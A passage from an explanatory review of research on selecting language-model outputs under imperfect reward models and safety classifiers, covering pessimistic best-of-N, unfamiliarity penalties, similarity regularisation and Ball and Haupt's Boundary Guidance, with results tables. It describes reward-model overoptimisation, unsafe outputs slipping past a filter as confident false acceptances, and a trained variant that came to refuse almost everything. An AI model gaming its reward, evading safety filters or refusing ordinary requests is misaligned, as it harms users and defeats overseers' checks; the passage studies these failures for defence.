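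Wachi and colleagues therefore claim that pessimistic sampling protects against bad rankings, but they don't claim that it is better with every reward model. It makes most sense when developers can't test the reward model on enough false acceptances, or when they plan to use a larger N than they have tested. If a reward model has a good record at the product's N, ordinary filter-then-rank may produce fewer unsafe outputs than pessimistic sampling.

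### Pessimistic selection without a safety filter

The method adapts an earlier one, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), that has no safety filter. The earlier method penalises the same measure of concentration, the χ² divergence, relative to all the sampler's outputs instead of only the accepted ones. It does this by rejection sampling, drawing outputs and keeping each with a probability that depends on its reward. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the earlier method's guarantee on true quality doesn't weaken as N grows, whereas best-of-N gets worse if N is too large.

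One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model named OASST. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-N, but it didn't fall under the pessimistic rule. The study measured task performance, not safety.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that uses the same sampler and reward model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the sampler's outputs, and let C measure how much a better policy concentrates on outputs that the sampler rarely writes. Any such method will, in some cases, fall short of that policy by at least ¼ × ε√C. If ε is 0.1 and the better policy returns only a kind of answer that the sampler writes once in 100 tries, C is 100 and the shortfall is at least 0.25, on a scale that runs from 0 to at least 1. A better selection rule therefore can't fully make up for an inaccurate reward model, just as it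 can't make up for a poor filter.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. (Block worked on both papers.) Their alternative, "caution", lowers the reward of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the sampler. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest result.

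They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the sampler and OASST as the reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that the method transfers to new tasks. But on those two, the system did best when it ignored the reward entirely, so some of the benefit came from relying less on a reward model that was hurting results. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 is 1.5 points below its peak, although they describe it as rising at every N.

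They expect the results to carry over to safety but didn't test this. A response can be dangerous without being unfamiliar. For example, a false acceptance that combines a wrong dose with ordinary medical prose might look entirely familiar, and the penalty for unfamiliarity would then barely change its reward.

### Favouring typical answers

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, measure how typical an answer is by comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt:

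score = reward + β × average similarity to the sampled answers

A language model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A larger β favours typical answers, and β = 0 gives ordinary best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues also tried a penalty based on KL divergence, but it did not improve on best-of-N in most cases. They point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." are unrelated outputs under KL divergence but nearly the same under their similarity measure.

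One study drew up to 128 answers per prompt from two language models and reports that its method beat ordinary best-of-N in a wide range of settings. One set of prompts was about harmlessness, but the main judge was Eurus, a stronger reward model, so the test on those prompts measured agreement with Eurus and didn't count unsafe outputs.

Yu and colleagues object that the method compares every pair of answers, so the computation grows with the square of N. With cosine similarity, a developer can avoid this by scaling all the vectors to the same length and comparing each with their mean. This gives the same averages, and the computation grows only in proportion to N.

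A larger safety concern is that typical answers are only as safe as the sampler. Favouring them makes a refusal more likely if the sampler refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, but makes compliance more likely if it complies nine times out of ten. Applying the filter first would help, except where most of the answers it accepts are unsafe.

### Training the sampler to avoid borderline outputs

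Ball and Haupt change the sampler instead. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses reinforcement learning to steer a language model away from outputs that the safety classifier finds hard to judge. If t is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an output is unsafe, and u is a reward model's score for helpfulness, the training reward is:

- u − t if t is below 0.5
- u + t if t is 0.5 or higher

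The reasoning is that a filter makes most of its mistakes near its threshold. It passes clearly safe outputs and blocks clearly unsafe ones, so both are better for the whole system than borderline outputs. But the formula doesn't score the two ends equally. For the same helpfulness score, an output with t = 1 gets a full point more than one with t = 0, so the method relies on the helpfulness score to keep the model from learning to write blatantly unsafe text.

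Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter and Skywork as the reward model. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered system's answers to 1,000 new prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 3, and helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

| Model | Harmfulness before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
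|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27, 0.17 | 2.13, 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19, 0.04 | 2.72, 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07, 0.04 | 2.63, 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14, 0.03 | 2.77, 2.71 |

This experiment did measure safety, though with a language model as the judge. Harmfulness fell for all four models, and the one drop in helpfulness was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the experiment compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Without a version trained simply to lower t, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from avoiding the boundary and how much from safety training of any kind.

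Two variations went badly. When the reward left out helpfulness and used a symmetrical version of the safety term, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. The other three models did about as well as before. The second variation rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more blatantly unsafe, so that the filter would catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers instead of 33, but harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because it still missed some of the more explicit ones.

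Ball and Haupt didn't combine their method with best-of-N. The method would probably help most with false acceptances just above the threshold. An unsafe output that the classifier confidently rates as safe is already far from the threshold, so the training doesn't discourage it and could make it more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method depends on the classifier being more accurate far from its threshold. A developer who used the method would have to measure contamination and the reward tails again, because the new sampler would produce different outputs.
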